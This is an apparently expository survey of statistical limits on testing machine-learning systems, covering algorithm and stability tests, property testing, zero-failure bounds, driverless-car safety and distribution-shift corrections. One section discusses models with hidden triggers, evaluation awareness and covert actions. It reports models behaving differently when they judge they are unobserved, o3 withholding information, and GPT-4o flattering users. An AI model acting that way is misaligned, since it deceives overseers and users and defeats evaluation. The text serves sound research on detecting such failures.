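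Assuming a finite variance does not help, because the distributions with finite variance form such a collection. For each of these distributions, the false-alarm rate of the *t-test*, the usual test of a mean, approaches the nominal 5% as the sample grows, but at any given sample size the rate is close to 100% for some of them. Suppose a quantity equals p with probability 1 − p and −(1 − p) with probability p, so that its mean is zero. If p is one in a million, there is about a 99% chance that all 10,000 observations in a sample equal p. The sample then has no variation, and the t-test wrongly indicates that the mean is above zero.

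The theorem still holds when the tester looks at the data before deciding when to stop. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) states this sequential version and uses it to rule out useful upper bounds on the mean of a non-negative quantity. Lower bounds are possible, because the hospital can count every harm above 100 units as 100 and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the capped values, whose mean never exceeds the true mean. An audit can therefore show that average harm is high, but it can show that average harm is low only if the hospital knows an actual limit on the harm per film. If a contract caps compensation at 1,000 units, for example, 10,000 films give a margin of 13.6 units.

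### One model or the algorithm behind it

Fresh labelled examples are enough to test a trained classifier, even when the distribution is unknown, because the loss on each example is bounded. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) distinguishes testing a model from testing the algorithm that trained it. The *risk of a model* is its average loss on new cases, which for a classifier is its error rate. The *risk of an algorithm* at training size n is the average risk of the models it produces from random training sets of n examples.

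If an algorithm returns a perfect classifier from nine training sets in ten and one that is always wrong from the tenth, its average risk over training sets is 10%. A hospital that tests one of these classifiers will probably find no errors, which is accurate for that classifier but understates the algorithm's risk. Researchers often treat the two risks as interchangeable. For example, they may write that logistic regression performs well on a problem when they have tested only one model it produced.

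Luo and Barber study *black-box tests*, in which the tester has N labelled examples and can run the algorithm but cannot read its code. The tester may train on subsamples, altered examples or invented ones, choose each training set based on earlier results, and examine the trained models in full, but must stop after finitely many runs. Cross-validation is a black-box test that divides the examples into, say, ten parts and, for each part, trains on the other nine and tests on that one.

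The tester wants to certify that the algorithm's risk is below a threshold τ. A valid test does so with probability at most α whenever the risk is τ or more, for every algorithm and every distribution. Its *power* is the probability that it certifies an algorithm whose risk really is below τ. If the loss is unbounded and there are infinitely many possible examples, the power is never above α for any algorithm, which is the same conclusion that Bahadur and Savage reached for means. For a bounded loss,

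power ≤ α · ( 1 + (τ − R)/(R_max − τ) )^(N/n),

where R is the algorithm's true risk and R_max is the highest risk that any model could have on this distribution. (The exact formula uses a threshold slightly above τ, which makes no practical difference when N is large.) If each input has only one possible label, some classifier is always wrong and R_max is 1. The table gives the highest possible power for α = 5% and τ = 10%.

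| Labelled data, in multiples of the training size | Perfect algorithm | Algorithm with 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 14% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 41% | 15% |
| 29 | 100% | 24% |

With ten times the training data, a valid test identifies a perfect algorithm at most one time in seven, and identifying it every time takes about 29 times the training data.

### The trap example

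The proof compares the perfect algorithm with a modified copy. Any test uses only finitely many of the infinitely many possible examples, so there is always one that it almost certainly never uses. The copy behaves exactly like the original unless its training set contains that example, in which case it returns a classifier that is always wrong.

Suppose the distribution changes slightly, so that the trap appears about once in 95,000 examples. A training set of 10,000 then contains it 10% of the time, which raises the risk of the sabotaged copy to 10%. A valid test may therefore certify the copy at most 5% of the time. But 100,000 labelled examples contain no trap with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and in that case the tester sees the same results as it would with the perfect algorithm. The test's power for the perfect algorithm is therefore at most 5%/0.35, or 14%. If the loss is unbounded,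 the trap can be far rarer, because a single bad model can have an arbitrarily large loss. The division by 0.35 then disappears, leaving a bound of 5%.

A simple test has nearly the best possible power. It splits the data into batches of n + 1 examples, trains on n of them, tests the resulting model on the last one, and counts the mistakes across batches. With ten batches, an algorithm with a risk of 10% makes no mistakes 35% of the time, so ten correct answers are too little evidence that the risk is below 10%. To keep the rate of false certification at 5%, the test certifies a random one in seven of the algorithms that make no mistakes. With 29 batches, an algorithm with a risk of 10% makes no mistakes only 4.7% of the time, so the test can certify every algorithm that makes none. Cross-validation and resampling use the data more thoroughly, but they cannot do much better in the worst case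 because they still use only the examples that were drawn. If the algorithm has a risk of 5%, the batch test needs nearly 200 batches to certify it four times out of five.

Weaker claims are also hard to test. If both labels are equally common, a tester with n + 1 examples has only about a 10% chance of certifying that a perfect algorithm does better than tossing a coin. Comparing two algorithms is equally hard, since Luo and Barber show that any comparison can be rewritten as evaluating a single algorithm that returns a pair of models. With only one training set's worth of data, a valid test has at most about a 10% chance of confirming that the better algorithm is better, however large its advantage.

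With 100,000 examples, the tester could train 100 models on about 1,000 examples each and test the algorithm well at that smaller training size. But these models will usually be less accurate than the ones the hospital intends to use, and for an arbitrary algorithm, their risk does not bound the risk of models trained on 10,000 examples.

### Does stability help?

No one seriously expects logistic regression to contain a trap. A natural way to exclude traps is to assume *stability*, meaning that removing one training example has little effect on the model's predictions. Let β be the average change in the loss on a new case when one example is removed, taken at the position in the training set where this average is largest. For algorithms without random choices, Luo and Barber show that the risk of a trained model differs from the risk of the algorithm by at most 2nβ on average. With n = 10,000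 training examples and β equal to one in a million, this is 2 percentage points, so testing one model is practically the same as testing the algorithm.

A weaker stability assumption, that β is at most 2/n (one in 5,000 here), leaves the bound on power the same as with no assumption. The sabotaged algorithm easily meets this assumption, because removing an example changes its model only if that example is the trap, which happens about once in 95,000 times. But one in ten of its models is still useless, because each training set has 10,000 chances to include the trap. Assuming stability therefore either makes the problem easy or leaves it as hard as before, except when the assumed bound on β is in a narrow range around 1/n.

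For some algorithms, we can prove stability from how they work. Removing a training point from a nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, changes its predictions only near that point. Averaging many models trained on random subsamples also makes an algorithm more stable, though not necessarily stable enough for this purpose. It can also reduce accuracy, because each model is trained on less data.

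For more complicated algorithms one might hope to measure stability. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, showed that this is subject to the same kind of limit. They call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable if removing one training example changes the prediction for a new case by more than ε with probability at most δ. Let δ* be the true probability of such a change. When unlabelled data are plentiful, a valid black-box test certifies stability with probability at most

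α · ( (1 − δ*)/(1 − δ) )^(N/n).

For α = δ = 10% and N = n, a test can certify a perfectly stable algorithm at most 11% of the time, only slightly above the 10% allowed for an unstable one. A test can reach this limit with two training runs, one on all the examples and one without the last example, so thousands more runs on resampled data would not improve it. Certifying a perfectly stable algorithm every time requires 22 times the training data. Knowing that the algorithm produces only very simple models, such as straight lines, hardly changes the bound, because an algorithm can be unstable in ways the test misses even when its models are simple.

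This proof again requires infinitely many possible data values. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends it to data with finitely many possible values and to testers with limited computing power. If a tester can do only ten full-size training runs, it certifies a perfectly stable algorithm at most 29% of the time for α = δ = 10%, however much data it has. This is because instability can depend on the *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. An algorithm may be unstable for one seed in ten, and ten runs can easily miss all the bad seeds.

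If computing power is plentiful but data are scarce, the tester can get around the bound only by searching through nearly all possible inputs or labels. This is easy when there are only two labels, but searching through all possible images is not. For a task with two labels, unlabelled inputs count as much as labelled ones in the bound, so a better test than splitting the labelled data into batches may exist, though Luo and Barber leave the question open. They also suggest studying algorithms whose workings are partly known, such as a complicated program that computes features and passes them to a simple regression.

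### Systems that are retrained after approval

A hospital that has tested a classifier on 10,000 fresh films knows the classifier's error on S to within 1.36 percentage points. If the developer then retrains the classifier every month with the same training program, the result does not carry over to the new versions, even if the patient population stays the same. Approving the training program in advance, without knowing how it works, would take about 290,000 labelled films for a training set of 10,000, even if the program were perfect.

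Testing each version requires far fewer films. For twelve versions a year, the hospital can divide its 5% failure probability equally among the twelve tests. With 10,000 fresh films for each version, the margin of error grows only from 1.36 to 1.76 percentage points, and all twelve intervals are correct with probability at least 95%. The hospital must finish testing each new version before using it.

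Past versions can also provide evidence about the program. If more than one training set in ten led to a bad classifier, 29 good versions in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that each version was trained on its own independently drawn films. Developers usually add new films to the old ones, so the same trap could be absent from all 29 versions and appear in the thirtieth.

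### Does the rule belong to a known class?

Many of the guarantees for learning under shift require the labelling rule to belong, at least approximately, to a class such as halfspaces or monotone rules. *Property testing*, a field of computer science, studies how cheaply one can check this. The tester examines an unknown function f, which may be the true labelling rule or a finished model, and receives inputs from an unknown distribution together with their labels under f. In the *query* version it may also request the label of any input it chooses. For a finished model, this just means running it. With probability at least ¾, the tester must

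- accept if f belongs to the class;
- reject if f differs from every member of the class on more than a share ε of the distribution.

The tester may give either answer if f lies outside the class but within ε of it. A distribution-free tester meets these conditions for every distribution, but its answer applies only to the distribution the samples came from.

A tester can learn a rule from the class and check it on fresh samples, so testing need not take much more data than learning. It can take far less if the distribution is known. Suppose the inputs are d independent, evenly distributed yes-or-no features, and the class is *monotone conjunctions*, rules that output 1 only when every feature in some list is present. Only 3% of inputs have all five features in a given list of five, so for ε = 5% the tester can treat any rule with a longer list as "always 0". Only a few features can matter,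 and the number of queries does not grow with d.

An unknown distribution may put most of its weight on inputs that lack exactly one feature of a long list, and then every feature matters. Glasner and Servedio proved that a distribution-free tester for monotone conjunctions over d features needs at least about d^(1/5) queries. Chen and Xie (2015), in *Tight Bounds for the Distribution-Free Testing of Monotone Conjunctions*, raised this bound to d^(1/3) and found an algorithm that matches it for fixed ε, up to logarithmic factors. With a million features, testing takes on the order of 100 queries, while learning the conjunction takes about a million samples.

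Halfspaces turned out to be much harder to test. *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018) compared Glasner and Servedio's d^(1/5) lower bound, which also holds for halfspaces, with the d/ε samples that learning requires. Chen and Xie narrowed this wide gap by extending their d^(1/3) lower bound to halfspaces. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms then proved in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) that a tester without queries needs nearly as many samples as a learner, at least d/(ε log d). Chen and Patel showed in 2022 that queries hardly reduce this number.

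*Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) removed the remaining logarithm. Testing and learning halfspaces from samples both take on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε samples, where δ is the permitted failure probability. The most obvious tester, which accepts if some halfspace fits every sample, is also the best. It cannot succeed with few samples, because a halfspace can fit any labels on d + 1 points in general position. A perfect fit to 1,001 films with 1,000 features is therefore no evidence that the true rule is a halfspace.

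The proof compares two worlds and uses a secret list a of d numbers. Each input consists of d random values x, each +1 or −1, followed by a short binary code. In world A, the label b is +1 or −1 by coin toss, and the code stores the number obtained by rounding the weighted sum a·x down to a whole number and adding b. If a·x is 37.4, the code stores 38 when b is +1 and 36 when b is −1. Anyone who knows a can subtract 37.4 from the stored number, and the sign of the result is the label. This rule compares a weighted sum of the input's entries with zero, so it is a halfspace.

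In world B, the lock encodes an unrelated coin toss, and no halfspace predicts the labels much better than chance. The tester should accept in world A and reject in world B, but each sample gives only one equation for the d unknown numbers in the key. With far fewer than d samples, a slightly different key is almost always consistent with the same locks and different coin tosses, so the samples look the same in both worlds. Chen and colleagues found this construction with the help of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, after a few rounds of correcting errors in its proofs. The model did not find the construction again when one of them repeated the process.

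### Testers that may abstain

A tester can work with less data if it may decline to answer, like the learners that reject an unfamiliar target sample. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) introduced *distribution-robust* testers, which are designed for a particular distribution, such as one with independent, evenly distributed features. The tester must accept or reject correctly on that distribution, and on any other it may abstain but must not give a wrong answer. It does not have to determine which distribution the data come from, which would take an exponential number of samples.

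The table shows how the number of samples and queries grows with d for fixed ε, omitting logarithmic factors unless the logarithm is the main term. The results for halfspaces with abstention come from *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026). The known distribution is Gaussian for halfspaces and uniform for the other classes. The tester for monotone rules chooses all its queries in advance.

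| Class | Access | Known distribution | May abstain | Distribution-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | queries | no growth | no growth | d^(1/3) |
| Conjunctions | samples only | log d | log d | d |
| Halfspaces | queries | no growth | at most d^(2/3) | d |
| Halfspaces | samples only | √d | at least d^(2/3) | d |
| Monotone rules | queries | √d | between 2^(d^(1/4)) and 2^(√d) | exponential in d |

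Testing conjunctions is no harder when the distribution is unknown, provided the tester may abstain. A user can run such a tester without first checking that the features are independent, and any answer it gives is correct with the stated probability.

Testing whether a rule is monotone can take far more queries than testing under the uniform distribution alone, even if the tester may abstain on every other distribution. For example, a hospital might want to check that an additional symptom never makes a triage model withdraw a diagnosis. With a million features and ignoring constant factors, about 1,000 queries are enough if patients follow the uniform distribution. The tester needs at least three billion if it must also either abstain or answer correctly on all other distributions.

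## How much testing rules out a failure that is rare in tests and common in use?

A hospital that cannot verify a triage model's rule can still run the model on many cases and count the failures. With 10,000 labelled films, it can accurately measure an error rate of a few per cent. Some failures must be far rarer than that because a single one can kill people, and testing for them will usually find none. How much finding no failures proves depends on the number of tests and where the cases came from.

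### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, and a tester draws n independent cases. The system passes every test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A system that fails more often than this has less than a 5% chance of a clean record. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

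After 10,000 films with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1.2%. The 0.03% limit can't be lowered much, because a system with a failure rate of 2/n still passes all n tests 14% of the time. For 99% confidence, the limit after no failures rises to 4.6/n. If the system fails once in the n tests, the 95% limit is 4.7/n, and if it fails twice, the limit is 6.3/n.

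### Software that must almost never fail

The rule requires very long tests when the required failure rate is tiny. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. If ten copies are tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years, and the zero-failure rule requires three times as long without any failure.

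A target of one failure in a billion hours is less extreme than it looks. If one system on each aircraft fails at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many other systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

Systems that make few decisions are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate is no faster than normal use. An X-ray classifier is closer to the first case, although somebody still has to establish the right answer for each film.

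Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion from a Bayesian direction. They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate and watches the system run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it survives another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. (The two approaches give exactly the same bound on the failure rate, since after t₀ failure-free hours this observer is 95% sure that the rate is below 3/t₀.) An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must essentially have believed from the start that the system would last that long.

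Littlewood and Strigini find other kinds of evidence too weak to support that belief. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer without prior opinions should expect the next one to succeed with probability 11/12. Several teams can write the same program independently and combine the versions' outputs by voting, but experiments found that the versions fail together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

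### How far must a driverless car drive?

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American traffic causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

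Even a car twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail this test, because it has a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate.

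By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to its own analysis of five metropolitan areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. This distance almost exactly matches the one in Kalra and Paddock's example, but it does not show that Waymo passed their test, which requires zero deaths, because the company's announcement counts deaths together with serious injuries.

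The calculation also assumes what Lorenzo Strigini calls "invariance in a system and the way it is used" (quoted by Jones, 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for safety engineers). A company that keeps updating its software and adding vehicles and cities therefore cannot simply pool all its miles.

### Tests that do not resemble use

The zero-failure rule bounds the failure rate only on the distribution the tests came from. Butler and Finelli assume testing under actual operating conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers cannot predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knows how to compare the demands of the two.

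Waymo's crash record varies between cities. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though the sample there was small. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand, a condition that all these cities share and other places lack.

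For a rare condition, the rule has to use the number of tests under that condition. Suppose a car drives 275 million miles without a death, and 0.1% of those miles are in snow. The upper limit on the overall death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles. The limit for snow is based on only 275,000 miles, so it is a thousand times higher, at about 1,090. For someone who drives half their miles in snow, the test therefore guarantees only a rate below about 545 deaths per 100 million miles. It provides almost no evidence that the car is safe in snow, though the car may well be.

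### What hidden triggers do to an estimate

A tester who knows about the snow can at least report it separately. Srivastava studies a model with a trigger that the tester doesn't know about. The model behaves exactly like a safe one except when triggered. Triggered cases make up a share p_eval of the tests and a larger share p_dep of real use. L is the difference in average loss between triggered cases and all others. If the model always fails when triggered and never otherwise, L is 1.

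In world A the model is safe, and in world B it has the trigger. The expected losses in use differ by at least p_dep × L, and the observations are the same in both worlds unless a test happens to hit the trigger. All m tests miss it with probability (1 − p_eval)^m. The two-point bound then says that, in at least one of the worlds, the expected error of any estimate of the loss in use is at least

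(p_dep · L / 4) · (1 − p_eval)^m.

With 10,000 tests, L = 1, and a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 tests and in half of real use, the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The tester has to estimate a failure rate that is either 0 or 50%, and in one of the two worlds the estimate will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average. As with the infants, the two-point bound is half the smallest achievable error, which here is about 23 points.

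The next table keeps this trigger and varies the number of tests. The second column gives the zero-failure limit after a clean record.

| Tests | Limit on failure rate in tests | Chance that every test misses the trigger | Lower bound on error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 90% | 11 points |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 37% | 4.6 points |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5% | 0.6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.005% | less than 0.001 points |

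The limits in the second column are correct even in world B, where the model fails on 0.001% of tests and on half of the cases in use. They do not apply to use because the trigger is 50,000 times as common there as in tests. If a tester knew that no situation was more than C times as common in use as in tests, n tests without a failure would limit the failure rate in use to 3C/n. A limit of 1% would require 600 tests when C is 2 and 15 million when C is 50,000.

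### Choosing the tests or looking inside the model

The bound assumes a passive tester who takes whatever cases the test distribution supplies. Srivastava also proves a bound for adaptive testers, who choose each input after seeing the earlier answers, but it is far weaker:

(p_eval · L / 4) · (1 − m · p_eval).

In the example, this is about 0.000002. The proof scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so no sequence of queries finds it faster than chance. But such a trigger is on average just as rare in use, so missing it does little harm. An adaptive tester who knows what inputs to expect in use can check for the dangerous failures, those rare in tests and common in use, by submitting such inputs. For example, a hospital that suspects a problem with infants can have the classifier read infants' films. This does not work if finding the failure requires a cryptographic secret,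 as in the construction described earlier.

The single-author preprint is stronger in some parts than in others. The passive bound is correct and follows from standard steps. It describes the worst case, and Srivastava says it does not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers.

The part about looking inside the model is less reliable. It assumes a sample of inputs from real use and a *probe*, a program that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the trigger is active. The first step, estimating how often the trigger is active in use, is sound and useful. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the trigger is active and when it is not, and it flags 18% of the inputs in use. If nothing were triggered, it would flag 10%. Each percentage point of triggered inputs adds 0.8 points, so the trigger is active in (18 − 10)/0.8 = 10% of use.

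The second step combines this share with the average losses on flagged and unflagged inputs, but its formulas are wrong. If the model fails on every triggered input and on no others, its failure rate in this example is 10%, yet the formulas give 1.2%, however large the sample. A tester who knows the losses on a random sample from use does not need this step, because the average of those losses already estimates the failure rate. The first step is also difficult in practice, because a tester needs a collection of triggered inputs to know that the probe catches 90% of them.

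### Models that can tell a test from real use

For a language model, the trigger could be that a situation does not look like a test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. A model with this ability can detect the shift between S and T. If a model recognised every test and behaved badly everywhere else, p_eval would be 0 and p_dep would be 1, and no number of such tests would reveal the failure.

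In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Because the models were asked to make the distinction, the result doesn't show whether they make it unprompted.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model mentioned, without being prompted, that the situation might be a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The model may have recognised tests more often than this, because it can do so without writing it down. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations linked to this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent.

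In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that anti-scheming training reduced o3's rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. The training also made o3 mention tests more often in its reasoning, and the researchers found evidence that such reasoning lowers the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

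These results show that the shift exists and can affect behaviour, but they do not give p_eval for any dangerous failure. It helps the tester a great deal if the model sometimes mistakes tests for real use. If a model makes this mistake in 20% of tests and always misbehaves when it does, 14 tests will reveal the problem with 95% probability. If it misbehaves in only one in 1,000 of those cases, the tester needs about 15,000 tests for the same probability.

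Tests can also miss a failure because they don't measure it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI says in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the standard evaluations and small trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the launch measured flattery. Nothing in this account requires the model to have recognised a test. The zero-failure rule counts only failures that the tester can recognise as failures, so it could not rule out flattery that these tests did not score.

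One response is to build tests from real use. Later in 2025, OpenAI described replaying past conversations, with identifying details removed, and having a new model write the next answer. Such tests are hard to distinguish from real use because everything except the new answer comes from a real conversation. However, past conversations may differ from future ones. These tests are also harder to build when the model takes actions, because the replay has no record of how a website or a colleague would have reacted to a different action.

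### Extrapolating from the failures that do occur

If a failure is too rare to observe, a tester can try to predict its rate from more common events. The oldest methods of this kind in software engineering are *reliability growth models*. Engineers repeatedly run a program until it fails and fix the fault, then fit a curve to the falling failure rate.

Butler and Finelli tried this on a program from an earlier experiment. As engineers removed six faults, the program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08%. On the fitted line, the rate falls by a factor of about four per fault. If that trend continued, removing 23 faults would meet the one-in-a-billion flight target, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The estimate also depends on extending a line fitted to six points across another eleven orders of magnitude.

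Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, and the remaining ones are rare. Most of these models also assume that repairs work. A repair can introduce a worse fault, and gaining confidence that it hasn't requires running the repaired program for a long time.

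Testers of language models can measure more than the number of failures. A model that gives a harmless answer may still have had a small probability of giving a harmful one, and testers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same question or by using the model's output probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. It uses *extreme value theory*, which describes the largest values in a sample, to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among many more questions than the testers have tried.

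Here is an example with invented numbers. Among 1,000 test questions, the ten worst have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the very worst has one in 10,000. Making the question ten times rarer has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, by a third. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same factor:

| How rare the question is | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
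| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who has seen no harmful answers can thus predict that a service with millions of users will produce some. The paper reports useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many questions as in the test. This is far better than the zero-failure rule could do with the same data, but the forecasts require that users ask questions from the same distribution as the tester and that the pattern continues beyond the worst question tested. A hidden trigger breaks the second assumption, because the answers to ordinary questions contain no trace of it. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar objection to extrapolation for software in general. Engineers can test a bridge with heavier loads than it will carry, because it gives way when the load becomes too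 great. Software fails on particular combinations of events, and no single quantity increases as failure approaches.

Traffic injuries can be used to estimate deaths if the ratio of deaths to injuries is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers. On that assumption, driverless cars that cause 82% fewer injuries would also cause 82% fewer deaths. But a system that avoids nearly all minor collisions and occasionally fails to detect an obstacle at full speed would have a higher ratio, and the injury figures would not show this before the deaths occurred.

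Finally, a tester can create rare situations on purpose. If the car completes 3,000 independent test drives in snow without a failure, its failure rate per drive in snow is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The tester can repeat this for fog, ice and night driving, then average the limits, weighted by how often a given owner drives in each condition. The result doesn't depend on how common each condition was in the original tests. The method still assumes that the staged drives resemble real ones in the same conditions, and it covers only the conditions that the tester thought of.

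## Which assumptions restore a guarantee, and can they be checked?

Most guarantees under distribution shift need two conditions, one on how the inputs have changed and one on how the labels relate to them. For example, a car owner can correct for a shift in driving conditions by averaging the limits on the car's failure rate in snow, fog and ice, weighted by the time spent in each. The correction is valid if the weights are right and the car fails as often in each condition for the owner as it did for the tester.

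### Reweighting by a known density ratio

Write w(x) for the density ratio at an input x. Under covariate shift, every classifier h satisfies

err_T(h) = average over S of [ w(x) · mistake(x) ],

where mistake(x) is 1 if h mislabels the case and 0 otherwise. Estimating the target error this way is called *importance weighting*. Like weighted conformal prediction, it requires exact ratios and a source that contains every kind of target input.

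For example, 10,000 labelled films from the general hospital might include 240 mistakes among 8,000 younger patients and 240 among 2,000 older ones. At the geriatric clinic, younger patients have a ratio of ¼ and older ones a ratio of 4. Weighting each mistake by its ratio gives 60 + 960 = 1,020, so the estimated error at the clinic is 10.2%, which is correct.

The price is a smaller *effective sample size*:

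n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective size here is 10,000² / 32,500, or about 3,077. Hoeffding's inequality gives the estimate a 95% margin of 2.4 percentage points, the same as for 3,077 films labelled at the clinic. If a group makes up 1% of the source and half of the target, 10,000 films have an effective size of only about 400. In general, when no ratio exceeds C, the effective size is at least about n/C.

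Small changes in many features can together greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose films have 100 independent yes-or-no features, and each is present in 50% of source films and 60% of target films. The average squared weight is 1.04 per feature and 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, for all 100, so 10,000 source films have an effective sample size of about 200. If each feature is instead present in 70% of target films, the effective sample size is less than one. This may not be detectable from the sample, because the films with the largest weights are so rare under S that the sample probably contains none of them.

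Unlabelled target films allow a partial check. After weighting, the source films should have the same share of older patients as the target films, and the same share of any other feature. A mismatch shows that the weights are wrong. A match on the features compared does not prove that the ratio is bounded everywhere. It also provides no evidence for covariate shift, because the clinic's patients might be sicker than hospital patients of the same age with the same film. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, cite an argument by Michael Jordan that covariate shifts are no more plausible in practice than other shifts, especially when there are unrecorded factors.

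### Estimating new label frequencies

Label shift requires no density ratio for the inputs. Suppose a classifier flags a share s of the films with pneumonia and a share f of the others. Under label shift, both shares stay the same in use. If π is the new frequency of pneumonia, the classifier therefore flags a share q = πs + (1 − π)f of the target films, and

π = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the epidemic example, the classifier that looks for a shadow has s = 60% and f = 6%, and it flags 22.2% of the target films. The formula gives π = 0.162/0.54 = 30%, up from 5%. The classifier's target error is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 6% = 16.2%.

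With more than two labels, a *confusion matrix* replaces s and f. It is a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label. The user solves a system of linear equations, one per label. Lipton, Wang and Smola described this method for arbitrary classifiers in 2018.

With 1,000 source films and 1,000 target films, the estimate of π has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 21% to 39%. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating s, which is based on only the 50 source patients with pneumonia. With a weaker classifier, whose s was 10% instead of 60%, dividing by s − f would multiply the sampling error in q by 25. A classifier that always answers "no pneumonia" provides no information about π, because s and f are both zero. The user can check on source data whether s differs from f.

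The label-shift assumption is also partly testable. Under label shift, the share flagged in use must lie between f and s, so if the classifier flagged only 3% of a large target sample, the assumption would be false. More generally, the target films must look like a mixture of source films with and without pneumonia. The infants' films fail this test. But passing it does not confirm label shift, since the 22.2% flagged also fits covariate shift with only 9.4% of patients ill.

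### Transfer exponents

A density ratio compares S and T on every set of inputs, although a learner needs the comparison only where its classifier might be wrong. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure this more directly. The *excess error* of a classifier is its error minus the lowest error in the class H. Write E_S(h) for the excess error on S and E_T(h) for that on T. A number ρ is a *transfer exponent* from S to T if some constant c satisfies

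E_T(h)^ρ ≤ c · E_S(h) for every h in H.

If ρ = 1, the target error shrinks in proportion to the source error. If ρ = 2 and c = 1, a source error of 0.01% guarantees only that the target error is at most 1%. Threshold classifiers show how this can happen. Suppose the true cut-off is 0, T is uniform around it, and the density of S just above it is proportional to the distance from it. A classifier that puts its cut-off at a small positive t is wrong on a share of T proportional to t but a share of S proportional to t², so the source data contain few of the inputs that would reveal the mistake.

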